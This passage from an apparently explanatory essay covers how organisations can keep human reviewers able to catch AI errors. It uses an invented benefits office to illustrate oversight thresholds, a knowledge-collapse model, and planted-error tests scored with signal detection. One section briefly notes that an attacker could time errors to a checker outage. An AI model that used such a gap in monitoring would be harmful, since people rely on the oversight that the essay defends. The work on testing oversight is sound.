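- *Reconstruction.* She can rebuild the reasoning behind a decision under time pressure, without an automated summary. She works out how back pay turned into "monthly income" and what the decision should have been.
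- *Boundary awareness.* She recognises when a case should not go ahead, for instance because a document is missing, and passes it to someone else.

Lin and colleagues hold that strength in one of these capabilities cannot make up for failure in another. A reviewer who is excellent at spotting odd files still cannot correct one if she cannot work out the right answer.

For software, healthcare and education, Lin and colleagues list what an overseer must understand, how to test that understanding without AI, and what failure looks like, but they don't set a numerical threshold. For example, doctors might review patient charts into which testers have inserted errors, but Lin and colleagues don't specify how many of those errors a doctor must find.

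### How this differs from bias, complacency and deskilling

Lin and colleagues distinguish falling below the threshold from three better-known problems, because each calls for a different response.

| Problem | What goes wrong | In the benefits office | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | The reviewer defers to the AI | She could have spotted the back pay but accepted the refusal | Warnings, training in scepticism |
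| Complacency | She monitors less closely | She never opened the payslips | Alerts, closer monitoring |
| Deskilling | She can no longer do the task by hand | She cannot decide a claim from a blank form | Regular manual practice |
| Falling below the threshold | She can no longer verify, reconstruct or see limits | She opens the payslips, suspects a mistake and cannot tell what it is | Work that keeps requiring her to reason |

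Automation bias is different from lacking the knowledge to check an AI's work. A reviewer may defer to the AI too much and still know enough to recover when something goes badly wrong, while a colleague who distrusts every refusal may not know how to check one.

The line between the threshold and deskilling is less clear. Lin and colleagues write that doctors need not be able to diagnose without AI, but must be able to list possible diagnoses and detect contradictions. Making that list is a large part of diagnosing. In the drills they propose, the overseer must also reconstruct the task from first principles without the AI. People could probably lose the mechanical parts of a job, such as remembering a programming language's syntax, and still meet the threshold, but they would have to keep much of the reasoning.

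### Whether oversight collapses or fades

Lin and colleagues also claim that oversight often collapses once understanding falls below the threshold, rather than declining gradually with it. While the AI works well, its performance hides what its users no longer understand, so nobody notices the loss. When something unusual happens, someone has to identify which assumption failed and decide what to do. People who have lost the understanding cannot do this, so small losses built up over years cause a large failure. More accurate AI does not remove the danger, because rarer errors give people less practice and make the loss harder to notice.

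They argue for this claim but do not measure it. Their graph of human understanding falling below the threshold is a sketch that is not based on data.

A sudden failure can also follow a gradual loss of ability. Suppose reviewers could spot 90 percent of back-pay errors when the AI arrived, and lose ten percentage points a year (invented figures). The system makes almost no such errors for five years. Then the supplier changes how it reads payslips, and the office suddenly discovers that its reviewers catch only 40 percent of errors. A yearly test would have shown their steady decline.

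A steady decline in ability can still have disproportionate effects. If an intervention needs verification, reconstruction and boundary awareness, and each independently works 90 percent of the time, the intervention succeeds 73 percent of the time. If each drops to 70 percent, it succeeds only 34 percent of the time. Deadlines can also turn a small decline into a failure. A reviewer with 22 minutes can reconstruct a file that takes her 20 minutes, but not once she has slowed to 24. However, files differ in difficulty, so across 4,000 claims a week the misses would rise gradually. An office should therefore expect performance to decline gradually, though faster at some stages than others, and will have to choose the minimum ability it will accept.

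### The knowledge-collapse model

A community might have a real tipping point even if individual overseers do not. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model of one. In the model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, which people share, and knowledge of the particular case. For a benefits reviewer, the first includes how late-paid wages usually appear on payslips, and the second includes what this claimant earned and when.

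A reviewer who works through a hard file learns about both the case and late wages in general. She benefits from getting the case right, but what she learns about late wages mostly helps other people. The AI gives advice only about the case.

In each period, people first choose how much effort to put into learning. Effort pays better when general knowledge is good, because the facts of a case are useless to someone who cannot interpret them. It pays worse when the AI already supplies those facts. The community then pools what people have learned, and the stock of general knowledge changes as follows:

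*1/X′ = 1/(X + λIe) + Σ²*

Here *X* is the stock now and *X′* is the stock in the next period, both measured by how precise the knowledge is. *e* is each person's effort, *I* is the size of the community that pools its learning, and *λ* is how much shared knowledge a unit of effort yields. *Σ²* is how much the world changes between periods, which makes old knowledge less useful. If *X* is 4 and *Σ²* is 0.1, people must add about 2.7 each period to keep the stock at 4. If accurate AI leads them to add half as much, the stock falls to about 3.5. Learning is then less rewarding, so people cut their effort again.

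Whether this decline stops depends partly on the elasticity of effort, which is how sharply people cut their effort when the reward for it falls. The critical elasticity in the model is 4, which means that a 10 percent fall in the reward for a little more learning cuts effort by about a third.

The number 4 comes from comparing the effort needed to maintain the stock, *X*, with the effort people choose to make. When *X* is very small, keeping it from shrinking takes effort proportional to *X²*. People choose effort proportional to *X* to the power *ε/2*, where *ε* is the elasticity. If *ε* is above 4, this power is greater than 2, so people's effort falls below the effort needed as *X* approaches zero.

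With an elasticity above 4, there can therefore be a critical stock of general knowledge. A community that starts above it settles at a high level of knowledge, and one that starts below it eventually loses all its general knowledge. More accurate AI raises the critical stock, and beyond a certain accuracy, knowledge collapses from any starting point. With an elasticity below 4, more accurate AI still reduces general knowledge, but a community that has some settles at a level above zero.

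The model also explains how moderately accurate AI can help where very accurate AI does harm. Suppose a decision is right only if the reviewer has both the general knowledge and the facts of the case right. With these invented long-run figures, the results would be:

- Without AI, reviewers have the general knowledge right 95 percent of the time and the facts 60 percent, so 57 percent of decisions are right.
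- With moderately accurate AI, general knowledge slips to 90 percent but the facts improve to 85 percent, so 77 percent are right.
- With very accurate AI, the facts are right 99 percent of the time, but people have learned so little that general knowledge is down to 50 percent, and so is the share of right decisions.

Making AI more accurate helps little once the facts are nearly always right, while each further loss of general knowledge does more damage when little remains. The MIT Stone Center calls the best level of accuracy a "sweet spot". In the full model, which also counts the effort people save, the best accuracy can be zero.

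### What the collapse result depends on

The result holds only if the facts of a case are worth nothing without general knowledge and people ignore how much their learning helps others. An employer could change the second condition by paying reviewers to write up difficult cases. The result also depends on how closely the two kinds of learning are linked. If a 1 percent cut in effort reduces the contribution to shared knowledge by only half a percent, the critical elasticity rises from 4 to 8.

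In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out that nobody has measured the elasticity that the collapse depends on. They expect it to differ between fields, since licences, liability and reputation give doctors and lawyers reasons to keep learning. They suggest studying how much less people contribute to public knowledge as AI tools spread. Such a study would be useful, but its result could not be compared directly with the critical value of 4, which describes how people respond to the reward for learning rather than to AI itself.

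Existing evidence is consistent with the model but doesn't confirm it. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study of Stack Overflow, a public forum for programming questions, which found that the number of questions fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable platforms, in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Programmers may be doing less of the reasoning they used to do in public, or they may have moved it to private chats. Kallel and El Louadi also propose checking whether AI advice eventually gets worse in fields where people have stopped learning, because they think the AI draws on the same stock of knowledge. In the original model, however, the AI's accuracy is fixed, and its advice loses value only because people no longer know enough to use it.

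The basic model also leaves out any general knowledge that AI adds. Kallel and El Louadi object that AI already adds some, for instance through AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider a version of the model in which AI contributes general knowledge. If it contributes even a little, the stock of general knowledge no longer falls to zero, although more accurate advice about individual cases still lowers it. This is more reassuring for the quality of decisions than for control. An AI system could publish excellent guidance on late wages, but reviewers who judged the system by its own guidance would have no independent check on it.

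In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model treats everyone in a generation as identical and does not let generations overlap, so no experienced person can teach a newcomer. Robbins argues that including such people would change the model's main results about stability. A retired caseworker who trains new reviewers every spring might preserve knowledge that no reviewer has a personal incentive to acquire.

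The model shows that a community could fall below a critical level that nobody chose or noticed, but it gives no reason to think that any particular office is near such a level.

### Enough, and the charge that any cutoff is arbitrary

Capability theorists have debated minimum levels for a different reason, to decide what a society owes its members. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sen saw basic capabilities mainly as a way to set a cutoff for poverty, rather than to rank people's living standards. *Capabilitarian Sufficiency* (Nielsen and Axelsen, 2017) defends the more general view that justice requires everyone to have enough of each central capability. It argues for a separate minimum for each one because, as in Nussbaum's theory, more of one capability does not make up for too little of another.

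Both points also apply to control of AI. An office has reason to aim for enough skill rather than as much as possible, because reviewers can't decide claims while they are training. Even a board that deliberates well needs someone who can read a payslip.

Nielsen and Axelsen also hold that inequality above the minimum does not matter in itself. Drydyk (2021) notes in *Healthy enough?* that one can accept a minimum without accepting this claim. That seems wise for control of AI, because if all seven board members understand the AI system well enough but one understands it far better, the other six may simply follow her.

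Critics often object that any cutoff is arbitrary. If a reviewer who catches 90 percent of errors is good enough, why not one who catches 89 percent? Timmer (2021), in *Thresholds in Distributive Justice*, gives two replies. Sometimes the purpose of a minimum determines where it lies, as when people need enough food to be well nourished. And even when the exact line is disputed, some people clearly fall below it, such as survivors of the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, whose basic needs were unmet.

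Timmer also observes that a threshold can be valuable because of the purpose it serves. Minimum levels for control are thresholds of this kind, so they can be set according to what a function of control requires. Suppose the office promises to decide the 400 most urgent claims each week during an outage, and a skilled reviewer needs an hour for each (invented figures). If reviewers work about 37 hours a week, the office needs 11 who can decide a claim unaided in an hour. This minimum isn't arbitrary, because ten reviewers could decide only about 370 claims.

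Someone still has to choose the 400. Similarly, the board must say how many wrongful refusals it will tolerate before the office can compute how many errors reviewers must catch. Such choices are still arbitrary, but they are about harm rather than technical questions of skill, so claimants and taxpayers can argue about them.

Timmer defends giving some weight, but not absolute priority, to the number of people who reach a minimum level. Suppose reviewers must catch 90 percent of wrongful refusals, and each sees five a week. Raising five reviewers from 88 to 90 percent brings five more people up to the minimum and saves one more claimant every two weeks. Raising one reviewer from 40 to 80 percent saves two more claimants every week, though that reviewer is still below the minimum.

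### Every citizen, every overseer or a few experts

Nielsen and Axelsen's account gives a reason to include every citizen. Political capabilities depend on what other people have, since one vote is worth less if someone else has ten. So having enough means having about as much as everyone else. For critical reflection, a decent level is enough. Applied to AI, this suggests that citizens need roughly equal power over whether a public office uses it, but not equal skill at judging it. A claimant should be able to understand why the office refused her claim, notice if it has her wages wrong, and know where to object, but she doesn't need to be able to audit the system.

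In the knowledge-collapse model, a larger community that pools its learning is more resilient, which adds a practical reason to involve many people. The way it pools that learning also matters. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues find in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* that replacing specialised local AI aggregators with a single global one makes learning worse in at least one respect.

The argument for requiring every overseer to reach the minimum level is fairness to individuals. An ordinary file in the benefits office goes to one reviewer, so if only 12 of the 40 reviewers could spot a back-pay error, 70 percent of claimants would get one who could not. Giving reviewers work they cannot check is also unfair to them. Lin and colleagues argue that someone who signs off decisions she cannot check is there mainly to take the blame. They want an office that cannot keep its overseers above the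 threshold to redesign the work, narrow the overseers' role or move responsibility to a team that can handle it.

Relying on a few experts is cheaper and may produce better experts. If 200 wrongful refusals a week are spread over 40 reviewers, each sees five, whereas eight specialists would see 25 each and learn faster. But the other reviewers must still recognise which files to send them. Experts also fall ill, resign or gradually adopt the supplier's views, and a board that cannot follow their reasoning depends on them much as it depended on the AI.

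### Whether a group can do what no member can

Teams also raise the question of whether a group can have a capability that none of its members has. Suppose one reviewer reads payslips well, another knows the law on unpaid wages, and a third knows how the AI system stores income. Together they find an error that none of them could have found alone. People who believe in collective capabilities would say that the group has the capability to find the error and its members do not. Those who think that only individuals have capabilities would say that each reviewer can find the error with her colleagues' help, which makes the colleagues a conversion factor.

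Both descriptions fit the facts, but they suggest different tests. If the office tested the three reviewers separately, all would fail, although the panel would pass. If the legal expert resigned, the panel could no longer find the error, even though the other two reviewers would be as skilled as before. Lin and colleagues suggest treating understanding as partly collective, spread across roles, documents and routines. An office should test whoever makes the decision, so it should test reviewers together if they decide as a panel and individually if they decide alone.

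Still, a panel cannot combine knowledge that none of its members has. Suppose the office sends disputed refusals to panels of three, drawn at random from the 40 reviewers, and that some reviewers are qualified in the sense that they could reconstruct such a case on their own. If 12 are qualified, 28 are not, and the chance that a panel has no qualified member is

*28/40 × 27/39 × 26/38 = 0.33*

The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of qualified reviewers, all invented, and the chance that qualified members form a majority.

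| Qualified reviewers out of 40 | Panels with nobody qualified | Panels with a qualified majority |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50% | 10% |
| 12 | 33% | 21% |
| 24 | 6% | 65% |
| 31 | 1% | 88% |

With 12 qualified reviewers, a third of the claimants who dispute a refusal would face a three-person panel on which nobody could reconstruct the case alone. With 24, that share falls to 6 percent. But one qualified member is enough only if she can persuade the other two. If they side with the AI and outvote her, the panel needs a majority who can see the error. As the last column shows, about a third of panels would lack that majority even with 24 qualified reviewers.

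The office could instead reserve a seat on every panel for a qualified reviewer. Twelve qualified reviewers would then be enough for 12 panels at a time, though the office would have to know who they are. All 40 reviewers would still need verification and boundary awareness, because each decides ordinary files alone. The board needs at least four members who can follow evidence about patterns of error, since four of its seven votes settle a question.

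## Testing whether people can catch AI errors without help

An office that reserves a panel seat for a qualified reviewer has to find out which reviewers are qualified. The easier way is to use a checklist. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) discusses how auditors might check compliance with Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems. An auditor could confirm that a reviewer has had training, has been warned about trusting AI too much, and has a stop button. But a reviewer could meet all these requirements and never have noticed a wrongful refusal. The alternative is to give reviewers decisions that contain errors and see whether they catch them. This takes far more time and expertise, and Langer and colleagues expect that regulators will need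 some combination of checklists and tests.

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, work out how an organisation could test verification capacity and what it should do with the result. Verification capacity is people's ability to detect a specified kind of error without the usual automated checker.

Suppose the benefits office adds a checker, a separate program that compares the AI system's income figures with the payslips and warns the reviewer when they don't match. Reviewers come to rely on the warnings. Then the checker stops working one Monday, and the usual 4,000 claims arrive that week. The office plans for experienced reviewers to do the checking themselves, and the test should establish whether they can.

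### Planting known errors

Gan and Gan's procedure, applied to the office, has five steps:

1. *Name the error.* "Wrong decisions" is too vague. The office might choose refusals in which the AI system counted back pay as regular monthly income, and require reviewers to catch them before the refusal letter goes out.
2. *Say what evidence remains if the checker fails.* Reviewers would still have the payslips, unless the same fault also blocks access to documents.
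3. *Plant known errors among verified cases.* Experts who are not taking the test establish the right decision for a set of files that no reviewer has seen. They then introduce the back-pay error into some of them.
4. *Test people with and without the checker.* The difference shows how much the checker contributes.
5. *Count false alarms as well as misses.* A false alarm is a correct refusal that the reviewer overturns. Someone who overturned every refusal would miss nothing.

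The test files should resemble the ones that reviewers would face during a real interruption. If the checker fails because a large employer has changed its payroll software, reviewers will have to read unfamiliar payslips on the day they lose the checker's help. A test on last year's payslips would make them look better prepared than they are. Gan and Gan's measure covers only whether people detect errors, not how quickly, so the office should also hold reviewers to the 22 minutes they have for a real file.

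### Scoring hits and false alarms

In an invented example, two reviewers, Ruth and Daniel, each take a test with 100 wrongful refusals and 100 correct ones. Ruth catches 90 of the wrongful refusals but also overturns 60 of the correct ones. Daniel catches 70 and overturns five correct ones. Ruth has the higher hit rate, but that may be because she is more willing to overturn refusals in general.

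Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. It assumes that each file makes a reviewer suspicious to some degree. Wrongful refusals arouse more suspicion on average than correct ones, but some wrongful refusals look ordinary and some correct ones look odd. The reviewer overturns a refusal when her suspicion passes a threshold, called the criterion. If she lowers her criterion, she catches more errors but also raises more false alarms, without getting better at telling wrongful refusals from correct ones.

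Her ability to tell them apart is called sensitivity, or d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). It is the distance between the average suspicion that the two kinds of file arouse, measured in standard deviations:

*d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)*

The function *z* turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve. It is 0 for 50 percent, about 1 for 84 percent and −1.645 for 5 percent. Someone who guesses has equal hit and false-alarm rates, so her d′ is 0. Ruth's d′ is 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03, and Daniel's is 0.52 + 1.645, or about 2.17. On this measure Daniel is much better at telling wrongful refusals from correct ones, although he catches fewer errors. If he lowered his criterion until he raised as many false alarms as Ruth, he would catch nearly all the errors.

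The square of d′ is also useful because it adds up across independent sources of evidence. Combining two equally good, independent readings of a file cancels part of their noise and raises d′ by a factor of about 1.4, which doubles its square. An office can therefore work out how much of its performance comes from people and how much from the checker.

### Separating the person from the checker

Gan and Gan illustrate this with a hypothetical organisation whose staff detect 50 percent of errors without the checker and 91.1 percent with it. The false-alarm rate is 5 percent in both cases.

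- Without the checker, d′ is 0 + 1.645 = 1.645, and its square is 2.71.
- With the checker, d′ is 1.348 + 1.645 = 2.993, and its square is 8.96.

The checker therefore contributes 8.96 − 2.71 = 6.25. People with no training in the task would catch about 13 percent of the errors, which accounts for 0.25 of the remaining 2.71. The trained staff's capability accounts for the other 2.46.

To detect 90 percent of errors unaided, with the same 5 percent of false alarms, the organisation's staff would need a d′ of 2.926. Its square is 8.56, and subtracting the 0.25 leaves a required capability of 8.31. The organisation has less than a third of that. The checker supplied most of the capability behind the 91.1 percent detection rate, which had seemed comfortably above a 90 percent target.

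An organisation can also tolerate more false alarms while the checker is down. At a false-alarm rate of 20 percent, the same staff would detect 78.9 percent of errors instead of 50 percent, and a 90 percent target would require a capability of 4.26 instead of 8.31. The benefits office could do this by sending every mildly suspicious refusal to a panel, if it had enough panels. It might also need less human capability in reserve if it postponed some decisions or used another independent checker.

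### How much capability to hold in reserve

Reviewers who meet the target on the day the checker fails may not meet it a few months later. People forget and resign, and an office that responds by booking a training course has to wait for the course to have an effect. Suppose that a share *q* of capability survives each period and that new training takes *L* periods to count. If the requirement is *R*, then the stock *S* that the office needs when the interruption begins is

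*S = R / qᴸ⁻¹*

In Gan and Gan's example, *R* is 1, *q* is 0.9 and *L* is 4. An office that starts with exactly 1 meets the requirement on the first day, but falls to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729 over the next three periods, before any new training helps. To stay at or above 1, it must start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.372.

With the same *q* and *L*, an organisation that must detect 90 percent of errors needs a starting capability of 11.4, not 8.31, which means detecting about 96 percent on the first day. If it started at 90 percent, it would detect about 81 percent by the fourth period.

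The required stock is smaller if training that began before the interruption is due to take effect during it, if checking by hand during the interruption keeps people in practice, or if the checker is back before the *L* periods are over. A promise to retrain people after the checker has failed does not reduce the required stock.

To estimate *q*, an office would have to repeat the test over time and record how much unaided checking and training each reviewer did between tests. It could then separate the skill reviewers kept from the skill they gained through practice. Losing experienced staff also lowers *q*. In the benefits office, five of the 30 reviewers who once decided claims leave each year, so *q* would be well below 1 even if nobody forgot anything.

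### How a better checker can leave people weaker

Gan and Gan also simulate three organisations that differ only in how good their checker is. In each period, every organisation chooses how much to spend on training and on practice (doing some routine work by hand) so as to minimise the sum of this spending and the expected harm from missed errors. The checker is unavailable 20 percent of the time on average, and capability shrinks by 15 percent a period without practice or training.

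The table shows what happens when the checker fails after working for a long time.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Capability | Detection while it works | Detection when it first fails | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

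Replacing the weakest checker with the best one raises detection from 86.8 to 99.3 percent while the checker works, but lowers detection at the moment the checker fails from 75.0 to 21.5 percent. Staff who had the best checker then do little better than untrained people, though they recover most of the difference within ten periods because the organisation starts rebuilding immediately.

These results come from a model, not measurements. Gan and Gan chose its parameters for illustration, and a period has no fixed length. The model shows that a better checker can leave people weaker, and why, but it cannot be used to estimate how large the effect is in a real office.

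A good checker leaves few errors for people to catch, so making staff more capable adds less to detection. By the model's formula, raising staff capability from 2.46 to 3.46 increases detection by about 11 percentage points with no checker, 7 points with the weakest checker and about a tenth of a point with the best one. Practice and training cost the same in each case, so an organisation with the best checker buys less of both.

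Bainbridge described automation taking practice away from operators, but here the organisation deliberately gives practice up, correctly foreseeing that its staff will lose skill. It bears all the harm from missed errors, so it is not saving money at someone else's expense. It benefits from the better checker because its total expected cost falls.

An organisation that bears only part of the harm from errors has a further reason to neglect its staff's skills. With the intermediate checker, an organisation that bears 30 percent of the harm keeps a capability of 0.57 instead of 2.46, and detects 23 percent of errors instead of 50 percent when the checker first fails. A benefits office is probably in this position. A claimant who is wrongly refused may lose her flat, while the office pays for an appeal if she makes one.

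A checker that is down 20 percent of the time may have many short failures or a few long ones, and the pattern matters. When a long failure begins, an organisation has more reason to rebuild skills, because training will probably take effect before the checker returns. In the simulation with the intermediate checker, an organisation with unpredictable failures never invests in capability if it bears less than 6.1 percent of the harm. With persistent failures, this cutoff falls to 3.4 percent. An office therefore can't work out how ready it needs to be if it knows only that its checker is available 80 percent of the time.

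The result that better checkers weaken people assumes that the checker substitutes for human skill. If it takes an expert to make sense of the checker's warnings, the two might instead be complements, and a better checker could make expertise more valuable. Even in Gan and Gan's model, skill and checking can reinforce each other when the organisation tolerates a false alarm rate below about 2.3 percent, but only where detection is below one half. Doctors in one study detected fewer growths without AI after using it for colonoscopies. This fits the prediction that checkers weaken people, but the study could not isolate the mechanism. Gan and Gan propose to test it by giving teams a checking tool in random order and repeatedly measuring how well each team does without it.

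### Minimising cost or guaranteeing a floor

An organisation that minimises expected cost gives little weight to unlikely events. Over a long simulated history, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8 percent of errors, while the one with the weakest misses 15.0 percent. But during interruptions, the organisation with the best checker misses 41.3 percent and the one with the weakest misses 23.0 percent. The best checker is still the better choice for someone who cares about the average, even if nobody maintains any skill of their own.

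A different aim is to set a floor, which requires people to detect at least a certain share of errors whenever the checker fails, however unlikely failure is. Gan and Gan calculate the cost of guaranteeing 50 percent detection. With the two weaker checkers, the floor adds no cost because the organisation already keeps enough capability to meet it. With the best checker, it raises the organisation's cost by about 15 percent.

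The best checker is still a better purchase than the weaker ones. In the model's units, it costs the office 0.701 a period, or 0.807 with the floor, compared with 1.203 for the intermediate checker. On these numbers, the office should buy the best checker and spend some of the savings on keeping its reviewers in practice. An office that only minimises expected cost won't spend the money on practice, so someone has to impose the floor. Regulators already do something similar by requiring pilots and nuclear reactor operators to have recent practice.

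With a floor, nobody has to estimate how often the checker will fail, which an office with two years of records could hardly know. A floor also offers some protection if errors do not arrive at random. A system update might break the checker and introduce new errors on the same day. An attacker could wait for an interruption, when the organisation with the best checker misses 78.5 percent of errors instead of 0.7 percent. But a floor for one kind of error gives little protection against an attacker who can choose another kind.

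### How many files a test needs

Gan and Gan estimate that a test with 100 wrong cases and 100 correct ones would measure d′ with a standard error of about 0.25 for the organisation in their worked example. If a reviewer scored 50 percent on such a test, her true detection rate at 5 percent false alarms could plausibly be from about 31 to 69 percent. The test can distinguish her from someone who meets a 90 percent target. But it cannot detect the capability she might lose in one period, 0.37 in the model, because the standard error of the squared d′ is about 0.8. Using 400 correct cases instead of 100 reduces the standard error of d′ to 0.16, because false alarms are rare and a small sample measures a rare event badly.

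At 22 minutes a file, a reviewer would need about two working weeks to review 200 files. The office could instead pool results from its 40 reviewers. If each spent one day on 20 test files, half of them wrong, the office would have results for 400 wrong cases and 400 correct ones. It would then know its average d′ about twice as precisely, but it would not know which reviewers to put on the panels.

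A reviewer who catches all five planted errors in a very short test has a hit rate of 100 percent, for which *z* is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) recommends a standard correction that adds half a hit and one case, so that five out of five counts as 5.5 out of 6, or 92 percent. The paper also warns that a person's score depends heavily on which tasks she gets. Testing her on forty versions of the back-pay error would reveal little about whether she can spot a wrongly recorded rent payment.

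Airports have more experience with planted errors than anyone who oversees AI. Their X-ray machines project images of guns, knives and bombs into pictures of passengers' bags and record whether the security officer notices. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1.2 million such images, shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. It took roughly 100 images per officer to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70 percent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between officers. That is enough for a first indication, but for decisions that affect an individual officer, such as compulsory retraining, experts recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. Reaching 0.9 took between 357 and 728 images per officer in a half-year.

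The number grew as officers' scores improved, because a test can't distinguish between officers when nearly all of them catch nearly everything. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the officers had become more skilled or now recognised the planted images. An office that reuses its test files would face the same uncertainty.

### Planted errors that do not resemble real ones

Officers who did better on planted images also did better in covert tests, in which the airport sent people through security with real prohibited objects. Officers who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had nearly 50 percent higher odds of passing a covert test. But officers passed only 79 percent of covert tests, a lower rate than on planted images. Buser and colleagues conclude that the scores are useful for comparing officers, but that an officer who catches 90 percent of planted threats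 should not be expected to catch 90 percent of real ones.

One reason may be that planted images can look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 officers rated 600 planted images. Their ratings suggested that 34 percent of such images had visible flaws or showed an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65 percent for images projected onto loose items in a tray and 8 percent for bags. An altered benefits file could also look fake, for example if its payslip had a different typeface.

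Test designers may also plant only the errors they can think of. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The other seven were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. People may miss different errors than AI systems do, but a benefits office should still include test files in which the employer's letter about back pay is missing, because a careless test designer would only alter numbers, which is easier.

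Some errors also matter more than others. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled experiment in which AI-written reviews led expert developers to find more minor problems in code but did not increase the number of serious problems they found. Counting all the problems together would have made this look like progress. The benefits office should therefore score wrongful refusals separately from misspelled addresses.

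How often errors appear affects how likely people are to report them. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people detect a smaller share of targets when 2 percent of images contain one than when 50 percent do, because they become less willing to report one. Half of the test files contain a wrongful refusal, but if 200 of the office's 4,000 weekly decisions are wrongful refusals, only 5 percent of real files do. Reviewers would probably catch a larger share of errors in the test than in their normal work.

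In principle d′ should correct for this, since it is meant to stay the same when the criterion moves. In practice it may not. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, told 31 airport officers to flag bags more readily than usual, and their d′ fell. The formula assumes that suspicion varies equally for files with and without an error. Prohibited objects differ a great deal in how hard they are to see, which probably spreads out the suspicion they arouse. Sterchi and colleagues therefore recommend also calculating an alternative:

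*dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)]*

Here *s* is the ratio of the two spreads, which they suggest setting to 0.5 for X-ray images when nobody has measured it. If *s* is 1, the formula gives d′.

The choice of *s* can matter a lot. With *s* at 0.5, Ruth scores 1.46 and Daniel 1.70, so most of Daniel's lead disappears. Raising the false alarm rate from 5 to 20 percent during an interruption would also help less, lifting detection from 50 to about 66 percent instead of 78.9. Nobody knows the right value of *s* for benefits files, and wrongful refusals vary in difficulty, so the office should estimate *s* by asking reviewers how confident they are in each decision. Until then, it should treat small differences in d′ with caution.

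Planting errors in the daily workload, as airports do with a few percent of bags, would make the test more realistic, but it can also change how people work. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that in a simulated screening task, planted targets led participants to find more tumours but nearly tripled false alarms, to about 20 percent. Participants got no better at telling scans with tumours from scans without. The benefits office could start cautiously by giving each reviewer two planted wrongful refusals and two verified correct ones a week, all for fictional claimants. This would take 4 percent of each reviewer's time and give her about 100 refusals of each kind in a year.

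### When the checker fails without anyone noticing

The reserve rule applies once people know that the checker has failed. It is worse if the checker keeps running but no longer works, for instance because it cannot read a new payslip format and so never warns about those claims. Reviewers may take the lack of warnings as a sign that the claims are fine.

Gan and Gan therefore recommend also testing the checker on its own, repeatedly and on new cases from current work. A fall in its d′ would reveal the problem before anyone reported a fault. The same score can help show whether people use the checker well. In their worked example, the checker contributes 6.25 to squared d′. Suppose it achieves that score alone, but reviewers who use it detect only 77 percent of errors, with 5 percent false alarms. Their squared d′ would then be about 5.7, so the checker would be adding only 3. Some of the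 missing 3.25 might be overlap, if the checker responds to the same cues as the reviewers, and some might be automation bias, if reviewers ignore their own doubts when the checker flags nothing.

AI advice can also shift the criterion, which a measure of sensitivity alone would not reveal. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that an AI system's recommendation changes how much evidence people consider sufficient, and so which mistakes they make. The office can check for this by calculating each reviewer's criterion, −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], with and without the checker. A reviewer with a higher criterion overturns less readily, so if hers rises sharply when the checker flags nothing, she is deferring to it.

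Another safeguard is for people to review some cases that the checker has not flagged. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for US food assistance. When the AI detected fewer errors than its designers assumed, reviewing only the cases it flagged met the target in 17 jurisdictions, while combining those cases with ordinary review met it in 25. This result also comes from a simulation, but the reasoning applies to the benefits office, because reviewers who open only flagged files cannot find errors that the checker has stopped flagging or could never detect.

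### Judgements without an answer key

All of these tests need someone who knows the right answer. For a question about back pay, an expert can find it in the documents and the law. But as Gaube and colleagues note, oversight also includes judgements about justice and fairness, where experts may disagree.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* that signal detection can also describe how well people detect unfair decisions, but that someone must first choose a standard of fairness. The choice is hard because reasonable standards can conflict. One might require the office to ask every claimant for the same documents, while another might require that seasonal and permanent workers who qualify face the same risk of a wrongful refusal. Seasonal workers change employers often and lose track of payslips, so a reviewer who accepts less paperwork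 from one of them makes an error by the first standard but may correct an error by the second.

The board could choose one standard and have experts mark the test files by it. The test would then measure whether reviewers can apply that standard. A reviewer who thought the standard unjust and didn't follow it would get a low score, even if she was right.

To judge evidence, a reviewer also has to reconstruct the right decision, as well as detect the error. Peh and colleagues suggest testing understanding separately: after someone submits her work, the examiner switches the AI off and asks her short questions about the work. She gets credit for correctly describing what it says or does, even if it is wrong. The office could ask a reviewer which income figure she used and why she left out the lump sum. Her answers would show if she had overturned the refusal only because the file looked odd.

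Most of what the board does is even harder to test this way. No expert can mark its members' answers about how many wrongful refusals to tolerate. Six members might agree on a number while the seventh rejects it because she knows what a month without income does to a family. A test that scored agreement with the majority would count her answer as a mistake.

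## Weighing the evidence that AI use weakens judgement

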